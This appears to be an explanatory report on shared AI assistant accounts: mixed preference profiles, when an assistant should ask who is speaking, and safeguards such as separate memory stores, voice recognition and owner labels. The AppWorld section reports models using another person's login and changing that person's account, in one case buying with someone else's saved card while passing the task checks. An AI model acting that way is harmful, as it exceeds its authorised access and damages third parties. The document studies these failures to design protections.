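- **Generality:** A family adventure film that slightly resembles all ten films can beat a film that one person would love. The top of the list then suits the account as a whole but neither Tom nor Ruth in particular.
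- **Dominance:** Tom has supplied most of the history, so new thrillers collect more similarity than new cartoons and can take every place on the list.
- **Presentation:** Even if the list contains something for each person, nothing tells Ruth which items are meant for her. If the first few are thrillers, she may stop looking.

### Matching a film to part of the history

Verstrepen and Goethals changed the score so that a film needs to match only part of the history well. Kaya and Bridge (2019), in *Subprofile-aware diversification of recommendations*, set out the rule. For each new film, the system considers every possible group of films from the account's history and calculates

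score for a group = sum of the new film's similarities to the group / (number of films in the group)^0.75

The film's final score is the highest it gets with any group. (An old film counts only if the new one is among its closest matches.) Here is how three new films would do on Tom and Ruth's account:

| New film | Similarity to the history | Ordinary sum | Best group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family adventure | 0.42 to all ten films | 4.20 | 0.75 |
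| Thriller | 0.5 to each of the eight thrillers | 4.00 | 0.84 |
| Cartoon | 0.9 to each of the two cartoons | 1.80 | 1.07 |

The new rule reverses the order. The cartoon ranks first because it closely matches two films, and the adventure film drops to last because its score comes from many weak matches.

The exponent controls how much a large group counts. An exponent of 0 would give the ordinary sum. An exponent of 1 would give an average, and the best group would then always be the single most similar film, so one stray choice could decide a recommendation. Verstrepen and Goethals chose 0.75 based on experiments.

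This weakens dominance without removing it. Under the ordinary sum, a new thriller ranks above the cartoon once Tom has watched four thrillers. Under the new rule he has to watch 21, but a busy viewer will eventually watch that many.

For a group of any given size, the best choice is always the films most similar to the new one. The system can therefore sort the history by similarity and check only the top film, the top two, the top three and so on. For a history of ten films, that means checking ten groups instead of all 1,023.

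High scores can still leave someone out. If the service has ten new cartoons that all score 1.07, they will fill a ten-film list and Tom will get nothing. Verstrepen and Goethals therefore added a step that builds the list like this:

1. Take the highest-scoring film and mark the films in its best group as covered.
2. Go down the ranking and take the next film whose best group contains at least one film not yet covered.
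3. When the whole history is covered, clear the marks and start again from the top with the films that remain.

The first cartoon covers both of Ruth's films, so the system picks a thriller instead of another cartoon. The thriller covers Tom's eight films, and the process starts again. The list alternates between cartoons and thrillers, much as if the service had divided it equally between two inferred users.

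The service can also use the best group to explain its recommendation. It can show the two cartoons beside the new one, and Ruth will recognize them.

In experiments on several datasets, Verstrepen and Goethals found that the method had advantages in handling the problems that shared accounts cause. It works only with item-based recommenders and records of what people chose, such as purchases or views, so it cannot represent something a person must avoid.

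Kaya and Bridge point out that the method can serve a single person with several tastes just as well. They used its groups, and those from six other methods, to make one person's recommendations more varied. Across three datasets of films, music and books, the method that most often did best was a simpler one of their own, which groups each liked item with its close neighbours. The groups that Verstrepen and Goethals use are therefore not always the most useful way to divide a history.

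### One answer instead of a list

A mistake in a list does little harm, because Ruth can quickly skip a thriller. A chat assistant usually gives one answer, and a steak recipe is no use to her. The assistant can still draw on only part of the history. When someone asks about dinner, it could look for a few notes that fit the request and each other, such as "vegetarian" and "less salt", instead of combining every note about food. It would still have to decide whether those notes belong to the person asking.

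The assistant could give a neutral answer that uses none of the stored tastes. This avoids giving Ruth a dinner meant for Anders, but everyone gets the same general answer a stranger would. Neutral answers work best when one precaution, such as leaving out peanuts, suits everybody. Applying every restriction on the account is less attractive, because Tom and Anders would get vegetarian, low-salt, peanut-free dinners for as long as Anders stayed.

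The assistant could also offer two labelled options, such as a vegetarian curry and a steak, so that people can find their own dinner without saying who they are. A label should describe only the food, since "the low-salt version Ruth's doctor recommended" would tell Anders something private about Ruth. Even an unexplained low-salt version might make him wonder why it was offered. Labelled options therefore suit only preferences that nobody would mind revealing.

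Asking a question takes more of the person's time but can settle the matter. The assistant can ask about the request rather than the person's identity. For dinner, "Vegetarian or not?" is enough, and it also works if Ruth is shopping for a guest. Before revealing Ruth's medical advice or spending her money, the assistant needs firmer evidence than a typed "I'm Ruth", such as a recognized voice or a separate profile.

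Finally, the assistant can guess who is asking when a mistake would do little harm, and take more care when it could do more. It might suggest films based on the tastes of the person most likely to be asking, but refuse to mention anyone's health. This seems the most sensible starting point because it interrupts people only when the possible harm justifies it.

### When a question is worth the interruption

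Suppose the assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that Ruth is asking and a 20% chance that Anders is. If it guesses Ruth, its expected cost is

chance of being wrong × cost of being wrong

The table applies this to three requests, with the person's lost time given in minutes. A wrong film suggestion wastes one minute, a wrong recipe ten, and a wrong weekly meal plan with a shopping list sixty. Asking a question always takes half a minute. All the figures are invented, including those for giving a neutral answer, which disappoints everyone a little, and for offering two options, which take longer to read.

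| What the assistant does | One film | One recipe | A week's meals and shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess that it is Ruth | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.2 × 60 = 12 |
| Give a neutral answer | 0.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Offer two labelled options | 0.3 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Ask first | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When an assistant does not know who is asking, it should guess which film to suggest, offer a choice of two recipes, and ask before planning a week of meals. People can compare two recipes quickly, but comparing two complete meal plans takes so long that it is better to ask first.

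The assistant should ask who is using it, rather than guess, when its chance of guessing wrong is greater than the inconvenience of the question divided by the harm of a wrong guess. For the recipe, that threshold is 0.5/10, or 5%. For the film, it is 50%. With only two possible people, guessing the more likely one is wrong at most 50% of the time, so the assistant should never ask about a single film.

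Asking is more worthwhile in a longer conversation. If someone asks for five films in a row, and the assistant would repeat the same wrong guess each time, the expected time lost by guessing rises to one minute, while asking one question still takes half a minute. The web search data from White and colleagues suggest that one person rarely takes over from another in the middle of a session, so the assistant should usually rely on the answer for the rest of the conversation, but not the next day.

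The calculation also assumes that people answer correctly. If 2% of people tap the wrong choice, the expected loss from asking about the recipe is 0.5 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.7 minutes, which is still less than the loss from guessing. Private information is different because a curious guest has a reason to lie and the harm can't be measured in minutes.

### Can a model leave a preference alone?

These options work only if the assistant can leave a stored preference out of its answer. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, found that language models are bad at this. In their opening example, a user asks for audio to help with sleep. The assistant has stored that the user likes music with a strong rhythm. That preference looks relevant because it is about audio, so the assistant recommends fast tracks.

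RPEval is a test built from everyday requests, each paired with a stored preference. The model being tested must decide whether to ignore the preference, use it alongside general suggestions, or build the whole answer around it. A language model generated each request first, then preferences to fit each of the three cases. Human annotators checked more than 1,000 examples, initially agreed on about 92% of them, and produced a final test set of 953.

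The table shows how often people and models chose correctly when they saw one preference at a time. The models' prompt included an explicit instruction to judge whether the preference applied.

| | Should ignore it | Should use it alongside general suggestions | Should build the answer around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
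| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

When a preference didn't fit the request, the models tried to use it 62% to 94% of the time. They did even worse when given several preferences at once, which is what a real assistant would have to handle. Given three to eight irrelevant preferences, humans ignored all of them 75% of the time, while the models did so 0% to 12% of the time.

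In written answers, the models rarely overlooked a useful preference. More often, they gave only suggestions that matched the preference when general ones would also have been suitable, or added matching suggestions that weren't needed.

Feng and colleagues trace the failures mainly to "attraction bias", a tendency to reuse words and styles already in the prompt. When a user asked for a present for a cat, irrelevant notes containing words such as "reunion" and "lively" pushed the model towards party ideas. The researchers also report that more capable models were worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, perhaps because they attend more closely to the prompt. The evidence is mixed. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, had the lowest score when given one preference at a time. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the newest dates from 2025.

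Reminding a model to check whether each preference applies may not help. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, answers handled every preference correctly 48% of the time without special instructions and 13% of the time with the reminder.

The researchers' own remedy, RP-Reasoner, did better, at 73%. It lists several things the user might want and ranks them in two ways:

- how closely the user's actual words match what someone who wanted that would probably have typed
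- how plausible each is, given the stored preferences

It then adds the two ranks and chooses the option with the lowest total. Someone who wanted fast dance tracks is unlikely to ask for help with sleep, so the first ranking counts against those tracks. On the harder RPEval questions, however, RP-Reasoner handled every preference correctly only 24% of the time.

All of these tests assume that the stored preferences belong to the person asking. With Ruth's account, the second ranking would be based on notes about three people. The first might not help either, because a liking for steak is relevant to a question about dinner even though it is wrong for some of the people who might be asking. If the assistant decides on a neutral answer, it would be better for its software to leave the notes out of the prompt than to include them and ask the model to ignore them.

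### When everyone is known but they disagree

An assistant can know who is speaking and still not know whose wishes to follow. When Ruth, Tom and Anders plan dinner together, it may recognize all three voices but still have to choose one restaurant.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, the study of simulated office colleagues, is the main test of this situation. In the model Yang and colleagues use, two rules override the weighted total described earlier. The assistant may not satisfy a junior person's request at the expense of a conflicting one from someone senior, and it may not reveal private information to anyone who lacks permission to see it.

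They tested three special cases of this model. In the first, colleagues of different rank gave instructions that could conflict, such as a chief executive halting a project and an engineer asking to continue it. The assistant had to choose which instructions to accept and then carry them out. In the second, it had to protect confidential records from people who claimed false authority or applied pressure, while still helping those with permission. In the third, it had to arrange a meeting among people who might not reveal all their free times at once.

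The table gives scores out of 100 for four of the strongest models. The first column is an F1 score, which falls if the model accepts instructions it should refuse or refuses ones it should accept.

| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Protecting private information | Helping authorized people | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
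| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never revealed a secret, but it also failed to give people much of the information they were authorized to have. An assistant that is unsure who is asking could likewise protect Ruth's information but fail to give it to Ruth when she needs it.

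Conflicting requests made the models less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out instructions correctly 94% of the time when people's requests were compatible and 87% when they conflicted. The models also protected privacy less well as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 at the start to 91.1 by the tenth round, so an assistant that passes a single test may still reveal private information later in a conversation.

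Scheduling meetings was the hardest task, partly because the model had to recognize that information was missing. GLM-5.3 succeeded 85% of the time when people gave all their free times and 75% when they gave only some. A weaker model, Llama 3 70B, often chose a time before asking for the missing information. An assistant on a shared tablet needs the same skill, because it must recognize that it doesn't know who is using it before it can ask a useful question.

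*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) uses ordinary software, rather than the model, to apply the rules about rank and access. The software looks up each person's permissions, prepares separate instructions for each person and calls the model once per person, without mixing their histories. It then checks each reply and substitutes a refusal for any that would reveal restricted information. With four models, the system kept private information safe in all the access tests and raised accuracy in following instructions by up to 48.9 percentage points. But it relies on a list of known people with fixed ranks and permissions. If the software can't tell whether Ruth or Anders is typing, it can't select the right permissions, and the safe choice is to allow only what both of them may see.

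Both studies also take the priorities as given. Yang and colleagues leave open how well models can combine people's preferences without such rules, so a high score doesn't show that an assistant would treat a family fairly.

Suppose the three people in the kitchen would rate their dinner choices like this:

| Dinner | Ruth | Tom | Anders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steakhouse | 2 | 9 | 10 | 21 |
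| Vegetarian curry | 9 | 4 | 4 | 17 |
| Pizza | 6 | 7 | 6 | 19 |

If everyone's ratings count equally, they go to the steakhouse, which has the highest total, and Ruth will be miserable. If Ruth's wishes come first because she pays for the account, they eat curry. If the aim is to make the least happy person as happy as possible, they eat pizza. An assistant could follow any of these rules perfectly, but the ratings don't show which is right.

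Yang and colleagues warn that the fixed ranking in their test is not a recommendation for real use. They argue that authority should come from explicit rules based on factors such as ownership and consent, and that people should be able to contest the assistant's decision. Ruth's ownership of the account is a good reason to let her decide what the assistant spends, but a much weaker reason to let her choose everyone's dinner. For dinner, the assistant could describe the three choices and let the people in the kitchen decide.

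## Which safeguards keep one person's preferences out of another's profile?

Asking who wants dinner, or offering both a curry and a steak, only limits the damage from a mixed profile. To keep Anders's taste for steak out of Ruth's profile, a system has to act earlier, when it identifies the speaker, writes a note or stores it. People can then look for any errors that remain. Researchers have tested few of these measures. Chen and colleagues collected 118 risks and found a built or tested response for only 32, only proposals for another 70, and nothing for the other 16.

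### Separate profiles and logins

The simplest safeguard is to give each person a separate profile, as streaming services do. One user, Igor, asked for this in *Multi-Profile Memory and Separate Interaction Styles in ChatGPT*, a post on OpenAI's user forum. Each profile would have its own memory, history and style, so that ChatGPT would no longer mix its memories of parents and children who share a device.

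Until OpenAI offers such profiles, a family can use separate accounts. If Tom has a linked teen account, his horror films stay out of the memory on Ruth's account, and she can manage some of his memory settings through parental controls. However, Ruth would have to pay for a second subscription, or Tom would have to use the free version.

The person typing may not be the one whose profile is selected. Qian and colleagues point out that people share passwords and leave sessions open. Suppose Ruth makes 80 requests on her phone, and Tom makes 20 on a tablet that opens in her profile. If he forgets to switch to his own profile half the time, hers receives 90 requests, and 11% of them are his. Without separate profiles, the figure would be 20%. The assistant also has only ten requests in Tom's profile to learn from.

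The family could avoid most of this mixing by setting the tablet to open in a guest profile with no memory. If Tom forgot to switch, he would get a less personal answer, but Ruth's profile would be unaffected. The figure of one half is invented, and published measurements of how often people fail to switch profiles are hard to find. Song and colleagues note that people still share single-user accounts despite earlier multi-profile designs.

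### Recognizing a voice or a face

Voice recognition can select a profile so that nobody has to remember to switch. During setup, each person records a few sentences, and the software turns each voice into a list of numbers. It compares the voice in each new request with the stored lists and chooses the closest match. If none is close enough, it treats the speaker as a guest.

A strict limit keeps Anders out of Ruth's profile but may reject Ruth when she has a cold. Loosening it helps the software recognize her more reliably but also lets in more guests. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the limit is set so that the software accepts guests as often as it rejects or misidentifies household members. If the rate were 2%, a family that made 20 spoken requests a day would face about 12 mistakes a month.

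*Improving Speaker Identification for Shared Devices by Adapting Embeddings to Speaker Subsets* (2021) reports that the speaker identification error rate in simulated households rose with the number of enrolled people. Adapting the voice comparison to each household's members cut the error rate by 28% to 39%.

*Baselines and Protocols for Household Speaker Recognition* (Sholokhov, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes homes as difficult places to recognize voices because requests are short, households differ, guests turn up, and some devices must learn voices from recordings that aren't labeled with the speaker's name. The researchers noted that many commercial products existed but there was no public test for comparing them, so they built one.

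Both teams assembled their tests from public recordings, not from families at home, so the results don't show how often software confuses a mother with her daughter, or how well it recognizes a fifteen-year-old boy whose voice may still be changing. Chen and colleagues also found no tested protection against someone who sounds enough like the owner of private information to pass for them.

Recognizing the speaker doesn't guarantee an answer suited to that person. In *AFA*, Al-Ratrout, Ravva and colleagues (2026) combined voice recognition with a separate memory for each person and tested the design with simulated users who took turns. On their measure of whether answers matched the right person, accuracy rose from 35.7% without separate memories to 61.3% with them.

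In a separate test with five computer-generated voices, the voice recognition was right in all 50 trials. That result is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%, and family members in a noisy kitchen would probably be harder to tell apart.

Qian and colleagues' system checks a face or palm before it searches the notes. If it searched by topic first, notes from all ten users would be ranked together. When no stored face or palm matches, the assistant answers without personal memory, which is a sensible way to treat a guest. With palm data, answers scored 26 to 31 out of 100 for the right person and 4 to 7 for the wrong one. Results with faces were similar.

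This safeguard requires the company to store data about each person's body. Like any form of attribution, it also gives the company a more detailed picture of the household. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation treats voice or face data as biometric when a company uses them to identify someone, and in most such cases requires that person's explicit consent. But the software may have to analyse Anders's voice to determine that he is a guest before he can consent.

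### Writing the owner's name into a note

An assistant that knows who is speaking can label every note it saves with that person's name. The most thorough test of such labels used logins rather than preferences. In October 2026, So and colleagues reported experiments in AppWorld, a simulation of apps such as Amazon, Gmail and Venmo with 99 invented users. They put all 763 of the users' past logins into one shared store, then gave assistants tasks for one user at a time.

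The researchers distinguished three events: another person's login reaches the prompt, the assistant acts with it, and the other person's account changes.

Exposure was common. Retrieving five notes per task produced the 84.7% exposure rate mentioned earlier, and the rate ranged from 29% to nearly 100% across 54 storage and search setups.

The models rarely used another person's login. DeepSeek Flash never did so in 60 runs when the notes described earlier tasks, but did so in three of 60 runs when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 never did so in 30 runs with notes that presented the logins as facts.

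In a stress test of what would make assistants misuse a login, the researchers gave each assistant a list of the user's logins but replaced one with another person's working login. Seven models each attempted 35 tasks. When the list presented the logins as records from the user's earlier sessions and named no owners, the models used the other person's login in 80% to 94% of runs and changed that person's account in 11% to 43%.

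The table shows how many of the 35 runs involved misuse when the researchers changed only the wording.

| Wording of the logins | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Grok 4.7 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record, no owner | 31 | 31 | 28 | 33 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| Record, owner's name at the end | 23 | 28 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 28 |
| The same, with a warning that some sessions were for other users | 1 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 23 |
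| Sentence about an earlier session, no owner | 9 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| Sentence about an earlier session, with the owner's name | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wordings in the last two rows differ only in the names. One begins "Earlier session" and the other "Earlier session for Norman Smith". Across these tasks and an earlier set, adding names reduced misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. Nearly all of that improvement came from four models, because the other three hardly ever misused the unnamed version.

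When the usernames were phone numbers, DeepSeek and Sonnet each misused an unnamed login in 17 of 35 runs and a named one in none, so the models weren't simply matching names to email addresses. Names also worked better than an instruction to use only the current user's logins. With unnamed records, that instruction reduced misuse from 31 runs to 13 for DeepSeek but only to 25 for Sonnet.

Restoring the user's own login beside the other person's had a similar effect. Even without names, misuse fell from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and to none for Sonnet. The stress test therefore shows how models behave in an especially risky situation, not how often they misuse logins in everyday tasks.

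Checking only whether the assistant finished its task would miss some of the harm. In 29 runs, assistants passed the official check while using another person's login. In one of them, DeepSeek ignored the owner's name at the end of a record, bought the requested earbuds with the other person's saved card, and passed all nine tests.

### When the label is wrong

Wrong names removed much of the protection. When every note named the current user as the owner, DeepSeek used the other person's login in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19. When the wrong name came at the start of a plain record, DeepSeek did so in 32 runs and Sonnet in 30. Wrong names are the most likely mistake on the family tablet, where software that takes names from the login would write "Ruth" on everything Tom and Anders said.

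The assistant also has to know who is asking now, since it can know that a note belongs to Anders without knowing whether Anders is holding the tablet. The prompts normally gave the current user's name and contact details. Models misused a correctly named login in 1 of 390 runs with those details and in 9 of 95 runs without them.

When memory held only the user's own logins, three models each completed three to five fewer of 35 tasks with named notes than with no memory. The sentence format may be partly responsible for this small drop, since models also relied less on stored passwords when the sentences had no names.

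An identity check may protect people better than a label. In a separate simulation of a shop's customer service, DeepSeek had to verify customers before acting. The prompt included another customer's record in 86 of 115 tasks, but the assistant accessed other customers' data no more often than it did without memory.

### Why preferences are harder to protect than logins

An assistant should never use one person's login for another without permission. In AppWorld, it could also look up the right login when it noticed the wrong name.

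Preferences have no such rule. The assistant should use Anders's allergy, and perhaps his fondness for steak, when Ruth is cooking for him, but ignore both when she is eating alone. The label is the same in both cases, so the assistant also has to work out who the dinner is for. And if it has no record of Ruth's taste in restaurants, it may have only Anders's to use.

The audit by Hu and colleagues confirmed misuse of another person's labelled preferences in about 2.5% of attempts at service requests, even when the current user's own preferences were available. When the user's own login was available, DeepSeek and Sonnet misused another person's login in 1 of 70 runs. Both tests show that neither kind of information is completely safe once it reaches the prompt, but they are too different, and the second is too small, to show that preferences leak more often than logins.

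Owner labels are still useful. After Anders leaves, Ruth could use them to find and delete everything the assistant saved about him, which she could hardly do if the assistant had written "the user" in every note.

### Separate stores

If the software never retrieves Anders's notes when Ruth is using the assistant, the model can't misuse them. In tests by So and colleagues, only dividing the store by user eliminated exposure to other people's logins. They recommend owner names as a secondary safeguard, after access controls.

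*MemOS* (2025) describes a system that gives each user a separate memory space. It can also separate roles within an account, such as a parent who runs a household and a manager who handles contracts. Ruth could use these roles to keep her work out of the family's shopping, but the system would need to make her doctor's advice about salt available in both roles.

Keeping people's stores completely separate has a similar drawback. If Anders's peanut allergy is recorded only in his own store, the assistant won't find it when Ruth plans dinner for three.

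Some systems therefore combine private and shared notes. In *AIM*, Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026) describe a Microsoft system in which a language model labels each note private or public. Everyone's notes are in one index, but the software excludes other people's private notes before searching it. When deciding whether a new private note should update an old one, the software compares it only with the same person's private notes. So a request from Anders for steak couldn't overwrite the note that Ruth is vegetarian, provided the system knew the request came from him.

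The researchers tested this design on 672 invented interactions with 93 users, covering coding, customer support, education and travel. The best model chose the right label 96.0% of the time, but that figure doesn't distinguish between the two possible mistakes, one of which is much more harmful. Labeling Ruth's medical advice public would let everyone see it, whereas labeling the family's dinner time private would only keep a useful fact from the others.

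Deciding what to do with each message was harder. A different model did best at choosing whether to create, read, update or delete a note. It made exactly the right choice 58.8% of the time, or 70.5% after adjusting for the effects of earlier mistakes.

Two labels are also too few for a household. The system treats health information as private, so it would hide Anders's allergy from the person cooking for him. If it labelled the allergy public, every user of the system could see it, including people outside the home. Johnson and colleagues suggest letting people share notes with a smaller group. Anders could then share his allergy with the household for a week and keep everything else to himself.

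### Finding and removing mistakes

A household with one account can still inspect what the assistant has stored. OpenAI lets people correct or delete items in ChatGPT's memory summary. A list below an answer may also show which chats, notes, files or emails contributed to it. If Ruth asks for dinner ideas and gets steak, she may be able to trace the suggestion to Anders's chat and mark that source as not relevant. However, the list may not include everything that shaped the answer.

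To remove information completely, Ruth would have to delete both the saved note and the chat it came from, then check the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but doesn't delete the source. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

Ruth would also need to know which notes to remove. The note "The user is allergic to peanuts" is wrong about her, but if she deletes it, the assistant may suggest peanuts to Anders. Adding his name to the note would be safer.

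Many people don't know enough about memory to use these controls well. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, all aged 19 to 27 and mostly well educated. Some thought memory lasted only for one conversation, others thought it added their chats to the model's training data, and several said they didn't know how it worked. One had turned memory on but never opened the page for managing it. On a shared account, someone who thinks the assistant forgets each conversation has no reason to clear its memory before the next person uses it.

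The interviewees wanted to decide what the assistant saves, see which notes it uses, and know when a new note replaces an old one. One wanted to "switch identities" by changing between sets of memories. The interviews were about individual use, not shared accounts, but several of these controls would also help a household.

The researchers suggest that an assistant could hold each new note until the user approves, edits or rejects it. On a shared account, this would be a good time for the assistant to ask whom the note is about. They also warn that more control means more work for users. If Ruth had to approve ten notes a day, she might soon accept them all without reading them.

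### Keeping a conversation out of memory

Anders doesn't need a profile if the assistant never learns from his conversations. ChatGPT has several settings that limit this, though not all are available on every plan:

| Setting | Does the chat use existing memory? | Can later chats learn from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary chat, personalized | Yes | No |
| Temporary chat, unpersonalized | No | No |
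| Locked chat | Yes | Regular chats can't learn from messages sent while it is locked |
| Project-only memory | Only from the same project | Only in the same project |
| Memory turned off | No | Not while it is off, but the chat stays in the history and can feed memory later |

The unpersonalized temporary chat suits a guest best. A personalized one would keep Anders's interest in steak out of ChatGPT's memory of Ruth, but it might still give him vegetarian suggestions or mention what her doctor said. He has to choose between the two before the conversation starts, and if anyone saves the chat, it becomes a regular one that ChatGPT can learn from.

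Project-only memory could serve as a makeshift profile. Ruth and Tom could each have a project, and neither's chats would draw on the other's. Some of the people Song and colleagues interviewed already used project folders to separate their work on shared accounts. But Tom would have to remember to open his project, and Ruth could still open it and read everything in it.

### When the account holder can read everything

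The controls that protect Ruth's profile also let her read and delete Tom's and Anders's chats and decide what the assistant remembers. One owner told Song and colleagues that paying for the account gave them the right to delete anything on it. A husband and wife who shared an account gave opposite answers about whether they were allowed to read each other's chats.

Reading someone else's chats often left no trace, but it sometimes had consequences. One parent read what her son had written after a scolding and felt uneasy about having seen it. Another participant asked the chatbot whether his girlfriend was to blame for an argument, and she read the chat and challenged him about it.

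Some parents share an account so that they can monitor their children's conversations. Many of the Saudi parents in *Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth* did this, and the researchers suggest that these parents may not have known about parental controls. Ruth has a good reason to supervise some of what Tom does, but if she can read every question, he may stop asking about things he needs help with. A linked account with limited parental settings would let her supervise some of his use and leave him more privacy.

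Sharing with strangers can expose even more. In the Saudi study, people who had bought shared subscriptions found earlier users' intimate information, and participants described medical records and personal photographs in shared histories.

Adults may have more to fear from a partner than from a stranger. Song and colleagues describe earlier research on partner abuse, in which survivors created secret email or social media accounts to stay in touch with people who supported them. One survivor said her ex-husband had logged into her Google account to track her location. Those cases didn't involve AI assistants, but an assistant's memory could give a controlling partner a summary of months of private questions. Someone who deleted a chat to hide it might not realize that the assistant's saved note about it remained.

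Owner labels could make this surveillance easier, because they would sort the notes by person. A separate store protects someone only if the account holder can't open it, but whoever pays for an account usually controls everything in it.

Telling people when someone else opens their chats may discourage casual snooping. In one study that Song and colleagues cite, people spied on their partners less when the partners could see it. Such alerts would do little against someone who monitors a partner openly.

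The law doesn't always account for several people sharing one login. *Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth* points out that Saudi Arabia's data-protection law assumes one user per account. Chen and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act recognizes that AI can affect people other than its direct users. They argue that rules should also specify whose information, instructions and permission are involved at each step.

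The EU's data-protection regulation gives rights of access and deletion to the person the data describe, whoever owns the account. But if a company can show that it can't identify that person, it generally doesn't have to comply unless the person provides enough information to be identified. If Tom wanted the company to delete what it had learned about him, he might first have to show which of the chats under his mother's name were his.
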